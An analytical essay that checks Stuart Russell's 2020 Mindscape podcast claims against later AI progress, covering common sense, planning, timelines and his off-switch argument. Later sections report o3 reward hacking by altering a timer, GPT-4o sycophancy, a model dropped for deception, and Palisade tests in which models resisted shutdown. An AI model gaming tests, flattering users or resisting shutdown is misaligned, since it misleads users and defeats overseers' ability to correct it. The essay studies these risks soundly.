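# Stuart Russell on Sean Carroll's Mindscape podcast (2020): his claims checked against later AI

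## The episode and the ideas behind it

On 27 April 2020, the physicist Sean Carroll released episode 94 of his podcast Mindscape, *Stuart Russell on Making Artificial Intelligence Compatible with Humans*. Carroll, then at Caltech, works mainly on cosmology and quantum mechanics, and had started the podcast two years earlier. Russell is a British computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, where he founded the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence in 2016. He and Peter Norvig wrote *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, a textbook that more than 1,500 universities have used. Carroll and Russell talked for 87 minutes about Russell's book *Human Compatible*, in which he argues that the usual way of building AI will become dangerous as machines grow more capable, and that a different design would keep them under human control.

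The episode was recorded in 2020, though people sometimes date it to 2019 because the book came out on 8 October of that year. Carroll opens by talking about the COVID-19 lockdown, and later mentions that the philosopher L. A. Paul had just been a guest. Her episode, Mindscape's *L.A. Paul on Transformative Experiences and Your Future Selves* (2020), appeared on 24 February. The date matters because AI changed a good deal within weeks of the broadcast.

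### AI in April 2020

Russell kept returning to the success of AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go. In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) dates its victory over the world champion Ke Jie to 2017. He also credits deep learning, which means training large networks of adjustable numerical connections on data, with big advances in recognizing objects in images, recognizing speech and translating between languages. These systems mostly did one job each. On Mindscape, Russell gave the example of a network trained on millions of animal photographs, which could only recognize animals.

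Neither man used the words "language model", though such models were already growing fast. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) traces their growth from 100 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network) to 17 billion by early 2020. But to do well at a particular task, these models typically needed further training on thousands, sometimes hundreds of thousands, of examples of it.

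Brown and colleagues at OpenAI published their paper in May 2020, a month after the episode. They trained GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters, and gave it tasks only as text, with an instruction and sometimes a few dozen worked examples, but no further training. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, GPT-3 scored 64.3% from an instruction alone and 71.2% with examples. The higher score beat the best specially trained systems that also had to answer without looking anything up. GPT-3 still did badly on some tasks, including judging whether one sentence follows from another.

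### Machines with objectives

About six minutes in, Carroll asked what "artificial intelligence" means. Russell answered that the field set out to make machines intelligent and settled, almost from the beginning, on one method, in which people give a system an objective and the system finds a way to achieve it. The objective might be a goal, such as a state that a plan should bring about. It might also be a reward function, a rule that scores behaviour, and the system should then behave in whatever way scores highest. His example was making money on the stock market.

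Later in the conversation Russell called this the standard model of AI. In his *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell* (2023) to a US Senate subcommittee, he explained that he borrowed the name from physics because control theory, statistics, operations research and economics share the same plan, in which people set the objective and the machinery works out how to achieve it. In the 2022 essay Russell gives two versions of the model. A problem-solving program receives a goal and a cost for each action, and looks for the sequence of actions that reaches the goal at the lowest total cost, much as a navigation app finds a route. A reinforcement learning system receives a reward function and a discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less, and learns from experience which behaviour earns the largest expected total.

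This definition is very broad, and Carroll wondered whether a pocket calculator would qualify. Russell accepted that there is no sharp line and described a continuum from a thermostat to human beings and beyond. A system's place on it, he said, depends on how complicated its surroundings are and how hard its objective is to achieve.

Carroll suggested that Go might belong nearer the route-finding end than driving does, and Russell agreed for two reasons. First, a Go program knows the rules, and a stone stays where the player puts it, whereas a driver cannot know what other road users will do. Second, everyone more or less agrees on what winning at Go means, but the objective in driving is unclear. Someone who says "take me to the airport" does not mean no matter what. If an earthquake brings down the Bay Bridge, the passenger does not want a 200-mile detour that arrives an hour after the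 flight has left. A human driver understands this without being told, and also balances speed against safety in a way that nobody has written down. Russell's worry about machines with fixed objectives starts from this difference between what people ask for and what they want.

### Rational choice and the pizza example

Carroll then asked whether all intelligence amounts to optimizing something. Russell's reply drew on economics, where researchers had a general account of rational choice by the 1940s. It starts from the idea that a person can in principle say which of two possible futures they prefer. Researchers then asked what those preferences must look like for the person to avoid acting against their own interests.

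One requirement is that preferences should not go round in a circle, which Russell explained with pizza. Anyone who prefers sausage to plain, and plain to pineapple, should also prefer sausage to pineapple. Someone with circular preferences might instead prefer sausage to plain, pineapple to sausage, and plain to pineapple. (In the transcript, Russell states the last of these the wrong way round, but the preferences form a circle only this way, and he clearly meant it.) If this person has a plain pizza, they will pay a dollar to swap it for sausage, another to swap the sausage for pineapple, and a third to swap the pineapple for plain. They then have the pizza they started with and three dollars less, and a trader can repeat the same swaps.

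The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed that if a person's preferences meet a short list of requirements like this one, the person's choices can be described as maximizing a utility function, which assigns higher numbers to better outcomes. When the outcome is uncertain, each number is weighted by its probability. If sausage pizza scores 10, plain 6 and pineapple 0, a coin toss between sausage and pineapple is worth 5, so this person should choose plain instead. The person with circular preferences can't be described this way, because plain would have to score lower than itself.

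Russell explained that the theorem concerns how choices can be described, and that nobody has to do such a calculation in their head. His example was blinking when a finger comes at your eye. The brain hasn't weighed the pain of a scratched eyeball against the downside of blinking, but a full calculation would lead to the same action. The theorem also doesn't restrict what people want, so someone who loves pineapple pizza and someone who hates it can both be consistent.

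Real agents fall short of the ideal because finding the best action is often computationally intractable. Roughly, this means that the computation would outlast the universe, and that doubling the size of the problem could multiply the time a billionfold. Russell concluded that humans do not behave rationally in this sense and that machines will not either, but he was interested in how much closer to the ideal machines might come than humans. So when he reasons about a very capable machine as a maximizer of some objective, he is using an idealization that he expects to fit better as machines improve.

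### How a large language model is made

The standard model describes AlphaGo well, but it is less clear how well it describes large language models. Most of the evidence from after 2020 concerns language models, so it helps to know how developers make them.

A language model estimates how likely any sequence of words is. The simplest kind, Russell told the senators, counts how often pairs of words occur. "Happy birthday", for example, is far more common than "happy under". Text generated from pair counts hardly looks like English. A model that uses the three preceding words can produce passable grammar but not a coherent train of thought. By Russell's account, the ChatGPT of 2023 used roughly the preceding 3,000 words and was trained on several hundred billion words. In pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, the network predicts the next word of a text that people wrote, and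 the training procedure repeatedly makes small adjustments to the parameters to improve the predictions. The resulting model is good at continuing text, but that does not yet make it helpful.

Further training makes it behave like an assistant. Russell explained that for ChatGPT, paid workers held many thousands of conversations in pairs, with one playing the user and the other a polite and helpful machine. The network learned to imitate these conversations. Then thousands of people ranked possible answers for accuracy, politeness and so on. The system learned a measure of quality from the rankings, and more training pushed it towards answers that score well on that measure. This stage is called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

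The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also describes a newer method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which developers train the model on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming, and reward it for correct ones. According to the report, recent gains have come increasingly from training after the first stage and from letting models compute for longer when in use, rather than from size alone. Developers also connect models to web browsers, memory and other tools to make agents, which pursue goals that users type in ordinary language.

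"Objective" could mean several things here. Developers fix measures in advance: success at predicting the next word, then a score learned from human rankings, then the number of problems solved. To that extent, training a language model fits the standard model, and the scored tasks bring it closer still to Russell's description of reinforcement learning. But those measures only shape the network's parameters. Nobody writes a goal into the finished network the way a chess programmer defines checkmate. The user's request is a kind of written goal, but it arrives after training, and the network has to interpret it using whatever it absorbed from human text. Testing can show whether the network fills in the unstated parts as a human driver would.

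Russell's account shifted as these systems spread. In the 2022 essay he expected the dangerous objectives to be ones that people had put into the machine. A year later he told the Senate subcommittee that language models may be forming objectives of their own, and that nobody had a way to find out what they were. He reasoned that pre-training teaches a network to imitate human writing, and that people write for purposes such as persuading a reader, selling a product or winning an election. A network that learns to write like them may also learn to pursue those purposes, and the conversation so far would determine which one it pursues. It might then try to convince one user that global warming is a serious threat and another that it is a hoax.

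His main example was a 2023 conversation in which "Sydney", a chatbot in Microsoft's Bing search engine, spent pages telling the journalist Kevin Roose that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. The example is suggestive but hardly decisive, since a network that was just continuing a love story might produce the same text.

In his April 2023 lecture *How Not To Destroy the World With AI*, Russell considered the hope that a machine imitating people would end up with human goals. He said that whether this is good depends on the goal. Everyone gains if the machine acquires the goal of mitigating climate change, but if it acquires the goal of drinking coffee, the person who wanted the coffee gets nothing. Acquiring someone's wish to rule the world would be much worse. "Imitation learning is not alignment," he said. Alignment usually means getting a machine's aims to match people's.

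### Four kinds of claim

Russell's claims on Mindscape fall into four kinds: descriptions of AI in 2020, forecasts, conditional arguments about future machines, and a design proposal. They can't all be checked in the same way.

Russell was describing the AI of his day when he said, for instance, that he knew of no machine learning system that could answer common-sense questions such as which animals could pick up a suitcase. Only evidence about systems that existed in April 2020 can confirm or refute such a claim. If a model from 2023 answers these questions easily, that shows the description was out of date by then, not that it was wrong when he gave it. GPT-3 is harder to judge because OpenAI published it a month after the episode came out and presumably had already done much of the work. Russell's description could therefore be fair to the published research and still miss what a laboratory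 already had.

Russell forecast that human-level AI would come towards the end of the century, after about half a dozen major breakthroughs. Its arrival by, say, 2035 would be strong evidence against that date, while decades of stalled progress would support it. For now the evidence is indirect. It includes how quickly researchers have overcome the obstacles he named and whether they used the methods he expected. Whether Russell has kept to his forecast is also relevant, although a change of mind would show only how he reads the evidence.

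The conditional arguments have the form "if a machine is capable enough and has a fixed objective, then it will have reason to act in a certain way". In the best-known one, the machine will have reason to prevent people from switching it off. A chatbot that lets people close the window does not refute this, because it may not meet the condition. Systems that come close to meeting the condition and behave as Russell predicted would support the argument, especially if they do so without an experimenter steering them into it and more often as they become more capable. A capable system that pursues a fixed objective and reliably lets people switch it off would count against the argument, as would a flaw in the reasoning. The argument may also be valid but not describe the machines that developers build, so it matters whether a trained network has a fixed objective at all.

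Russell's design proposal is that machines should aim only to satisfy human preferences while remaining unsure what those preferences are. Unlike a forecast, it has to be judged by whether it works. Mathematical results that hold under realistic assumptions about people would support it, and useful, full-sized systems that defer to people because of their uncertainty would support it more. Proofs or experiments in which the deference breaks down would count against it, as would years of failure to get beyond small demonstrations. In 2020 Russell said his group had run such machines only "in tiny little worlds". AI companies have mostly built something else, but this is weak evidence against the proposal, since they may have chosen on cost or speed. If another method kept capable machines under control, the proposal would be unnecessary but not necessarily wrong.

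Some of Russell's statements make more than one kind of claim. When he said that he expected human-level AI later than most AI researchers did, he was both making a forecast and describing expert opinion in 2020. He could be right about his colleagues' views even if his forecast is wrong.

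## Common sense, planning and the date of human-level AI

### Common sense in 2020

Carroll introduced common sense with a question from *Human Compatible*, in which fourth graders planning a roller-skating contest must choose a surface, such as gravel, sand or blacktop. Most people see the answer at once, but only because they know things the question leaves out, for instance that small wheels sink into sand. Russell replied that researchers had known since the 1960s that machines need this kind of background knowledge to understand language. For a long time they tried to write it down in mathematical logic, with limited success. He said it is hard, for example, to define in logic when an omelette is neither runny nor overcooked. By 2020 most of the field had moved to deep learning, in which the network gets only data and no built-in common sense.

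Russell said that no learning system could answer a question such as which animals could pick up a suitcase. He added that developers could make a system appear to have this ability by training it on millions of question-and-answer pairs and hoping that each new question resembled an old one.

A good test of this already existed. Aristo was a program from the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Seattle that took school science exams. Clark, Etzioni and colleagues (2019), in *From 'F' to 'A' on the N.Y. Regents Science Exams*, reported that it scored 91.6% on New York's eighth-grade exam and over 83% on the twelfth-grade one, counting only multiple-choice questions without diagrams. In 2016 the best system had scored 59.3% on the eighth-grade questions. (The roller-skating question probably comes from this line of work too. It reads like an item from the fourth-grade exams on which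 the institute first tried Aristo, though Carroll didn't give its origin.)

Aristo combined eight solvers, but the ones built on language models contributed most to its score. For each question, the program searched a collection of text for relevant sentences and gave them to the language model with the question and one possible answer. It repeated this for every answer and picked the one with the highest score. One question asked what happens to the particles in a block of iron when the block melts. Answering it requires some science (particles move faster at higher temperatures) and some common sense (melting something involves heating it). The researchers trained the language models on a set of general reading questions and several thousand science questions, so Aristo did not depend on millions of similar science questions.

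Clark and colleagues also tested whether Aristo's scores reflected any reasoning by giving it new kinds of puzzle with no extra training. It scored 94% at picking out the person who was "not tall" from a list of descriptions. In another test, reversing one word of a question reversed the right answer. Aristo got both versions right 67.1% of the time, against 25% for guessing. But it scored 6%, worse than guessing, at counting the objects someone was holding after picking some up and dropping others. The researchers concluded that Aristo was doing some form of reasoning, though probably not the way a person does.

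Aristo's mistakes are more relevant to Russell's suitcase example. In 17 of the 30 errors that the researchers examined, the program had found no text supporting the right answer. One of these questions asked for a difference between an eagle and a pelican, and no sentence in the collection compared them. Hardly anyone has written about which animals can lift a suitcase either, so a system would have to work it out from what it knows about trunks, hands, hooves and the weight of a suitcase. Russell's remark was too sweeping if he meant every question that takes common sense, because Aristo could answer some of those. But for questions like his own example, he was probably right about the systems published by then.

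It soon stopped being true. Clark and colleagues had also used ARC-Challenge, a set of harder school science questions, and OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) reports that GPT-4, a general language model, scored 96.3% on it. Any leading chatbot can now easily answer the suitcase question.

### The University of Tokyo exam

Russell's other example was a system by the Japanese researcher Noriko Arai. He said she had trained it to pass the University of Tokyo's entrance exam, although it understood none of the questions. It had learned statistical correlations between the words of a question and the words of the answer, he said, and "there's no reasoning process going on at all".

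Russell was wrong about the result. Arai's project at Japan's National Institute of Informatics began in 2011, but its Todai Robot (Todai is short for the University of Tokyo) never passed the university's entrance exam. The Japan Times (2016) reported that the team was giving up its goal of meeting the admission standard by March 2022. Arai explained that AI was bad at questions that require a broad grasp of meaning. Hanselman (2023) made the same mistake as Russell when he introduced Arai on a computing podcast as the creator of a robot that could get into the university, and she corrected him.

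In the exam, applicants first take a national multiple-choice test in seven subjects, on which they need roughly 80%, and then sit the university's own written papers. *The impact of A.I. on education* (Arai and Matsuzaki, 2014) reported that the system got 387 points out of 900 in a 2013 mock version of the national test. Three years later it got 525 out of 950, according to the National Institute of Informatics' press release *センター試験模試 6 科目で偏差値 50 以上* (2016). This was comfortably above average, and good enough for an 80% chance of admission to at least one course at 535 of Japan's 756 universities. People had rewritten the physics problems in a form that the system could process.

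Russell's description of how the robot worked fits the history questions. In a 2017 talk, of which HOPE English has a transcript, Arai said the robot "does not read, does not understand", and gave an example. To judge the statement that Charlemagne repelled the Magyars, the robot turned it into a question about whom Charlemagne repelled, then searched its texts for names near the same keywords. "Avars" ranked highest, so the robot marked the statement false.

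The mathematics solver worked differently. Arai and Matsuzaki explain that it first translated each Japanese sentence into logic, using a grammar in which every word has a formal meaning. It combined the sentences into one formula and rewrote this as a statement about real numbers. Then it applied quantifier elimination, which removes phrases such as "there is a number x such that". For example, "there is a real number x whose square is a" becomes "a is zero or more". For an exam problem, the simplified formula contains the answer. Arai said in her talk that the team had to supply 2,000 mathematical axioms and 8,000 Japanese words.

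On a mock of the university's mathematics paper for science applicants, Nagoya University and the National Institute of Informatics (2016) reported that the program fully solved four of the six problems with no human help. It scored 80 out of 120, compared with the student average of 30.8.

So the robot's best result came from formal deduction, which is reasoning by any ordinary standard. Russell said a few sentences later that the field would have to bring back this classical kind of AI. He may have had newer work in mind. In November 2019, a deep learning system from the same project scored 185 out of 200 on the national test's English paper, according to the National Institute of Informatics' *AI achieved a score of 185 on the English written exam*. Its developers still listed questions that need common sense among the unsolved problems.

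Language models have since passed the University of Tokyo entrance exam, which the robot could not do. The Tokyo company LifePrompt has given ChatGPT the exam every year since 2024, when it failed. Kyodo News' *In Japan, ChatGPT tops 2 universities' entrance exams* dates the first pass to 2025, with OpenAI's model o1, but a company official quoted in Asia News Network's *ChatGPT 'passes' U. of Tokyo's entrance exam with top score* (2026) seems to put that attempt below the passing range. ChatGPT 5.2 Thinking clearly passed in 2026, scoring 503 out of 550 on the science exam, where the best human applicant got 453, and 452 on the humanities exam, where the best got 434. It got a perfect 120 in mathematics for science applicants, up from 38 the year before. Teachers from a large exam-preparation school graded the written answers. Asia Business Daily's *AI Models Take University of Tokyo Exam...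 Surpass Top Human Scores* reported that Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview got 496 on the science exam.

ChatGPT earned only 25% on essay questions in subjects such as world history. These essays may just be very hard to score well on, since the Todai Robot beat the average student on a mock history paper in 2016 with 16 points out of 60.

High marks alone can't show whether a model reasons. The 2026 questions were new, so ChatGPT could not have memorized the answers, but it had presumably seen many similar problems. Researchers have therefore tried to look inside the networks. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied how one of the company's models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, names the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found that the word "Dallas" activated a pattern that stood for Texas, which helped to produce "Austin". When they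 replaced the Texas pattern with the one for California, the model answered "Sacramento", so it was using an intermediate step that did not appear in its text. They also found a more direct route from "Dallas" to "Austin", which looks more like the word association that Russell described. Their method gave them a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Recalling two facts in a row is also much simpler than solving a Tokyo mathematics paper, but it would be false to say that this model has "no reasoning process at all".

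### Planning at many levels

Russell spent longer on another missing ability, which he expected to need a major breakthrough. People plan at many levels at once. Someone writing a book is typing one letter of a word, which is part of a sentence in a paragraph in a chapter, and even a single keystroke takes hundreds of commands from the brain to the muscles. AlphaGo could look perhaps 50 moves ahead. If each move were a muscle command, Russell said, those 50 moves would cover about a tenth of a second, so a robot that planned in this way would be useless. Yet people plan to do a PhD, which by his estimate takes a trillion muscle commands. (At the rate in his Go example it would be nearer a hundred billion, but that hardly helps the robot.)

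Planning at several levels reduces the number of plans a machine must consider. With two options at each of 100 steps, there are about 10³⁰ possible plans, far too many to check. If the task splits into ten stages of ten steps, and the planner can work on each stage separately, it has only 1,024 short plans to consider per stage, or 10,240 in all. The saving depends on finding good stages, which Russell thought machines could not do. Since the mid-1970s, programs had been able to plan with a hierarchy that people supplied. He mentioned month-long factory schedules that break down into some 600 million operations. But no system could invent actions like "email someone" or "emigrate" for itself.

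AI agents now carry out long tasks without anyone giving them such a hierarchy. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), Thomas Kwa, Ben West and colleagues at the research group METR estimated that the leading agent of early 2025 succeeded about half the time on tasks, mostly in software, that take skilled people around 50 minutes. This length had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. By late 2026, agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. To fix a fault in a large program, an agent has to reproduce the fault, find the cause and test a repair, and usually nobody has listed these stages for it. That looks a lot like what Russell said was missing, at least in software. However, METR's measure is based on how long tasks take people, and an agent can finish a long task by following a familiar routine.

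Mathematical research is a harder test, because the useful intermediate steps may not exist yet. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million dollars each. About 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026). The computer-checked proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. Nobody could find a proof like this by planning one symbol at a time. But the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work. Whoever chose the method supplied the top level of the plan. If the method came from Buckmaster, the agents still filled in an enormous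 amount below that level. That is impressive, but closer to what planning programs could already do with a human outline.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found a clearer limit in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026). It asked two models to invent an AI training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Two newer models, which already knew of the method, did better but did not fully solve the task.

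Russell pointed out that people inherit most of their abstract actions from their culture, which built them up over generations, rather than inventing them. This may help to explain the mixed results. Language models learn from human text, which is full of such actions, in recipes, project plans, proofs and advice on how to get a PhD. So a model might acquire the hierarchy ready-made, without the breakthrough that Russell expected. Russell did not draw this inference on the podcast. If it is right, it would explain why agents do well at long tasks whose stages people have often described, and worse when they need a new idea. Epoch's result fits this explanation, but one experiment can't rule out simpler ones, such as poor choices about which experiments to run.

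### Whether deep learning would hit a wall

Russell told Carroll that Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, had said deep learning was "going to hit a wall, basically", and that researchers would then have to bring back logic, symbolic reasoning and explicit representations of knowledge. Russell gave no date or place for the remark, and his "basically" suggests a paraphrase, so it is safer to treat the prediction as Russell's own than as a quotation from Hassabis. Russell clearly agreed, and expected the next set of breakthroughs to come from whoever worked out how to combine deep learning with the older techniques.

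Some of this has happened. AlphaGo had already combined deep networks with a classical technique, searching through possible moves. In January 2026 Russell described the newer reasoning models similarly, as language models joined to classical algorithms that work systematically through many possible steps. Mathematicians who want to be certain of an AI-generated proof use a proof checker, a program that tests each step against the rules of logic. Proof checkers are traditional symbolic AI, and one was part of the Navier–Stokes result.

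But the Tokyo exam fits the prediction poorly. In 2023 Arai told Hanselman that mathematics "needs clear reasoning", and suggested that ChatGPT might pass the exam if it teamed up with her symbolic solver. Three years later ChatGPT had scored full marks on the mathematics paper for science applicants, without anyone writing 2,000 axioms for it. Russell's account of reasoning models also makes them sound more classical than many are. Developers can train a single network to write out its working by rewarding correct final answers. The same network then produces both the steps and the answer, with no separate search algorithm. If that counts as bringing symbolic reasoning back, networks learned to do it in ordinary text, which isn't what Russell was describing in 2020.

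Russell still makes this argument. Stellar Moments' *Stuart Russell* (2026), a written summary of his February 2026 interview on the AI Futures podcast, reports his view that the field has been stuck since 2012 on training circuits, meaning networks with adjustable connections. He argues that programs can express far more than circuits, and that developers have hidden this limit by using ever more data and computing power. He also points out that a person can learn from four or five examples what a machine might need billions of examples to learn.

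The point about circuits is sound for a single pass through a network, which performs a fixed number of operations. It is weaker for a model that writes down intermediate results and continues from them, or that writes a program and runs it. The point about data is harder to answer. GPT-3 could already pick up a new task from a few dozen examples, but only after training on more text than anyone could read in a lifetime.

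### Half a dozen breakthroughs

Russell acknowledged that even after the half a dozen breakthroughs in his forecast, something nobody had thought of might still be missing. He expected human-level AI towards the end of the century, and said most AI researchers expected it around the middle.

He was roughly right about his colleagues. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2018), by Katja Grace and colleagues, reported a 2016 survey in which researchers' combined answers gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by about 2061. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), also by Grace and colleagues, reported that the date had dropped to 2047 in a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers. However, these dates depend heavily on the wording of the question. When researchers in the 2023 survey estimated when machines would be able to take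 over every occupation completely, the 50% date was 2116. Russell's end-of-century forecast was later than both dates for tasks but earlier than the date for occupations.

His own expectations seem to have moved as well. In an interview published on 29 January 2026, he said that reasoning models were closer to human-level AI than language models alone, but that the field probably still needed new ideas. His gut feeling was that there was about a 25% chance of these breakthroughs coming before the AI investment bubble burst. Otherwise, he thought, companies would fail to earn enough from existing AI to justify their spending. He gave no year for either outcome. But in the February interview, as Stellar Moments summarizes it, he estimated the investment at around $3 trillion for 2026 to 2028 and said that current technology could not produce the returns to match. If he expects the bubble to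 burst within a few years, he is giving human-level AI roughly a 25% chance of arriving in that time.

That doesn't strictly contradict what he told Carroll, since a person can give an event a 25% chance of happening soon and still think it will more likely take many decades. But in 2020 he gave no hint that the chance of an early arrival was so large, and he told Carroll flatly that superintelligent AI was not imminent.

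Unless human-level AI arrives early, nobody will be able to check the forecast date for a long time, but people can already judge the pace of progress. Questions like the suitcase one became easy for AI within about three years, and AI passed the Tokyo exam within six. Russell also called driving unsolved, but by April 2025 Alphabet was reporting more than 250,000 paid driverless rides a week from its subsidiary Waymo. Progress has been faster than a forecast of steady progress towards 2100 would suggest, but this is weak evidence about the remaining obstacles, which may be the hardest.

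The number of breakthroughs is harder to check than the date. Russell told Carroll that half a dozen were needed but identified only one, the ability to form hierarchies of actions, and people can reasonably disagree about whether today's agents have it. Training models to reason step by step might count as another of the six or as an extension of earlier work. In February 2026 Russell still thought that AI was several major breakthroughs away from human level, but he had declined to say what the missing ideas might be when the January interviewer asked him.

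## Fixed objectives and the off switch

Russell's main warning is a conditional argument about the standard model, and it does not depend on when human-level AI arrives. It has four premises. People leave things out when they write down an objective. A capable machine pursues the objective as written. Intelligence alone does not add what people left out to the machine's objective. Any fixed objective gives the machine a reason to stop people from switching it off. If all four are true, people may notice a mistake in the objective only when they can no longer correct it.

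### King Midas and carbon dioxide

Russell's example of an incomplete objective was King Midas, who asked for everything he touched to turn to gold, got exactly that, and starved. Russell called the standard model an engineering mistake because it relies on people to specify objectives perfectly.

Carroll asked how, concretely, an AI would hurt anyone. Russell imagined telling a machine to return carbon dioxide to its pre-industrial level. The machine works out that the gas comes from human economic activity, so it gets rid of the humans. If its owners had also told it not to kill anyone, it would instead run a social media campaign for decades to convince people that having children is immoral, and humanity would die out.

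Suppose one plan restores carbon dioxide to its old level in 200 years with everyone alive, and another does it in 190 years with nobody left. A machine that scores plans only by how soon they succeed will choose the second, even without malice. The example is loose as climate science, because much of the extra carbon dioxide would stay in the air for centuries after emissions stopped, so the machine would have to remove it as well. But it would still have no reason to keep the humans alive. Russell's point was that people can forbid any scenario he describes, and the machine will then find one he hasn't.

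Hardly anyone disputes that written objectives are incomplete. The roboticist Dorsa Sadigh told Quanta Magazine (2020) much the same thing about driving as Russell did. Russell has kept to this premise. The Information interviewed him for *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible* a week after OpenAI scrapped a planned model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because tests showed it was deceptive. According to InternetUA's summary of the interview, *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026), he said nobody could build a machine that knows exactly what people want, and that he regretted popularizing the idea of "alignment".

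Russell used the fossil fuel industry as an example of a capable system that pursues a bad objective as written. He asked Carroll to think of it as an algorithm with replaceable human parts that maximizes profits while wrecking the climate, and that nobody can stop. But companies also lobby, break rules and change strategy, so this is more an analogy than evidence about machines.

### What training rewards

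A current chatbot asked how to restore carbon dioxide levels will suggest clean energy and reforestation, and can say that killing everyone is unacceptable. Russell said the request is reasonable to make of a person, who already shares our other preferences. A chatbot can at least describe those preferences. The worry about machines taking instructions too literally therefore looks dated. The more pressing worry is that the measure developers use in training can leave out things people care about, as Midas's wish did.

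METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) shows the difference. METR tested OpenAI's model o3 and found that it got a good score by cheating in 8 of 1,087 runs on a broad set of software tasks, and in 39 of 128 runs on a set of AI research tasks. The model could see the scoring code in the research tasks, which may explain much of the gap. In one case it was supposed to make a program faster, but instead altered the timer so that the program looked fast. METR then asked o3 ten times whether this kind of behaviour matched what the user intended, and all ten answers were "no".

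So o3 had understood the task. The most likely explanation for its cheating is that its training had rewarded passing tests, even by cheating, though METR could not inspect that training. METR had not designed the tasks to encourage cheating.

ChatGPT later had a similar problem. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and encouraged some of their worst ideas, and three days later it began withdrawing the update. In *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably weakened the main reward signal that had kept flattery in check. Some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the test results looked good. The added reward treated users' approval as a measure of their interests, which is the kind of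 flawed objective Russell warns about. However, OpenAI noticed the problem within days, and nothing stopped it from restoring the old version.

Uuk, Koivula and colleagues are more cautious in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026). They reviewed 19 studies of models released up to mid-2025 and rated the evidence for reward hacking "weakly plausible", partly because reward hacking was rare and it was unclear how often it arises in natural conditions. The rating describes the quality of the evidence, not how likely the danger is. Russell's second premise therefore needs rewording to say that capable models often pursue what training rewarded, even when they can say what the user wanted.

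### What Pinker and Mitchell wrote

Russell told Carroll that the psychologist Steven Pinker and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell believe a sufficiently intelligent machine will, by its nature, benefit human beings. He saw no reason why it would benefit humans rather than Antarctic krill, which are far more numerous. He said there was "no such magic connection" between intelligence and goodwill towards people, so designers would have to create one.

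Pinker had written nearly the opposite. In *Enlightenment Now* (2018), he argued that goals are "extraneous to the intelligence" and that being smart is different from wanting something. Russell starts from the same premise, but Pinker concluded from it that a clever machine has no particular reason to want power. He also thought that working out what a speaker means is part of intelligence, so a machine brilliant enough to run the world would not misread a simple request.

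Mitchell raised a different objection in the New York Times in October 2019, in response to Russell's warnings, and developed it in *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021). She argued that human intelligence is bound up with emotions, common sense and a sense of self, and that it isn't clear anyone could separate them. She therefore doubts that a machine could be superintelligent and still pursue an objective as blindly as the one in the carbon dioxide example. Her objection doesn't imply that intelligent machines will be kind.

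So Russell misdescribed both Pinker and Mitchell, though he was right that they expect less danger from intelligence than he does. Pinker's point about requests has held up well, since chatbots do understand them. But o3 understood what its user wanted and cheated anyway, so understanding isn't enough. Mitchell could reply that o3 is far from superintelligent. Russell's premise that intelligence alone doesn't give a machine human values still holds, but a model trained on human writing has absorbed a great deal about those values, and developers then train it further to act on them.

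### "You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead"

Russell said that robots above a certain size must have a big red off switch, and that people assume they could always use something like it to stop a machine. He compared them to someone who is losing to AlphaGo at Go and plans to just play a better move. He argued that a machine that is good at achieving its objective will have anticipated the switch, because being switched off is an obvious way to fail.

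Suppose a machine will certainly fetch the coffee if it keeps running, but there is a 10% chance that someone switches it off first. If the machine can disable the switch without any downside, doing so raises its chance of fetching the coffee from 90% to 100%. The same calculation works for most other objectives.

Russell's argument depends on the machine having only one goal. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad points out that a machine may have several goals, one of which could be respect for what people want. Whether it resists being switched off then depends on how much weight each goal has. A fixed objective could also include stopping on request, although its designers would have to make sure that the machine gained nothing by influencing whether the request came. Russell's claim about "any fixed objective" was therefore too strong. It holds for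 objectives that leave out the off switch, which people will often forget to include.

Palisade Research, a nonprofit group, ran the best-known test in 2025. It gave models a series of mathematics problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. Models that got round the shutdown and carried on counted as resisting. According to Thorstad, the final version covered thirteen models, and OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted between 88% and 95% of the time. An instruction to allow the shutdown cut this to 2% for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% when the instruction took priority over all others. Results varied with the wording and position of the instruction, and *Existential Indifference* (2026) cites rates as high as 97% despite explicit instructions not to interfere.

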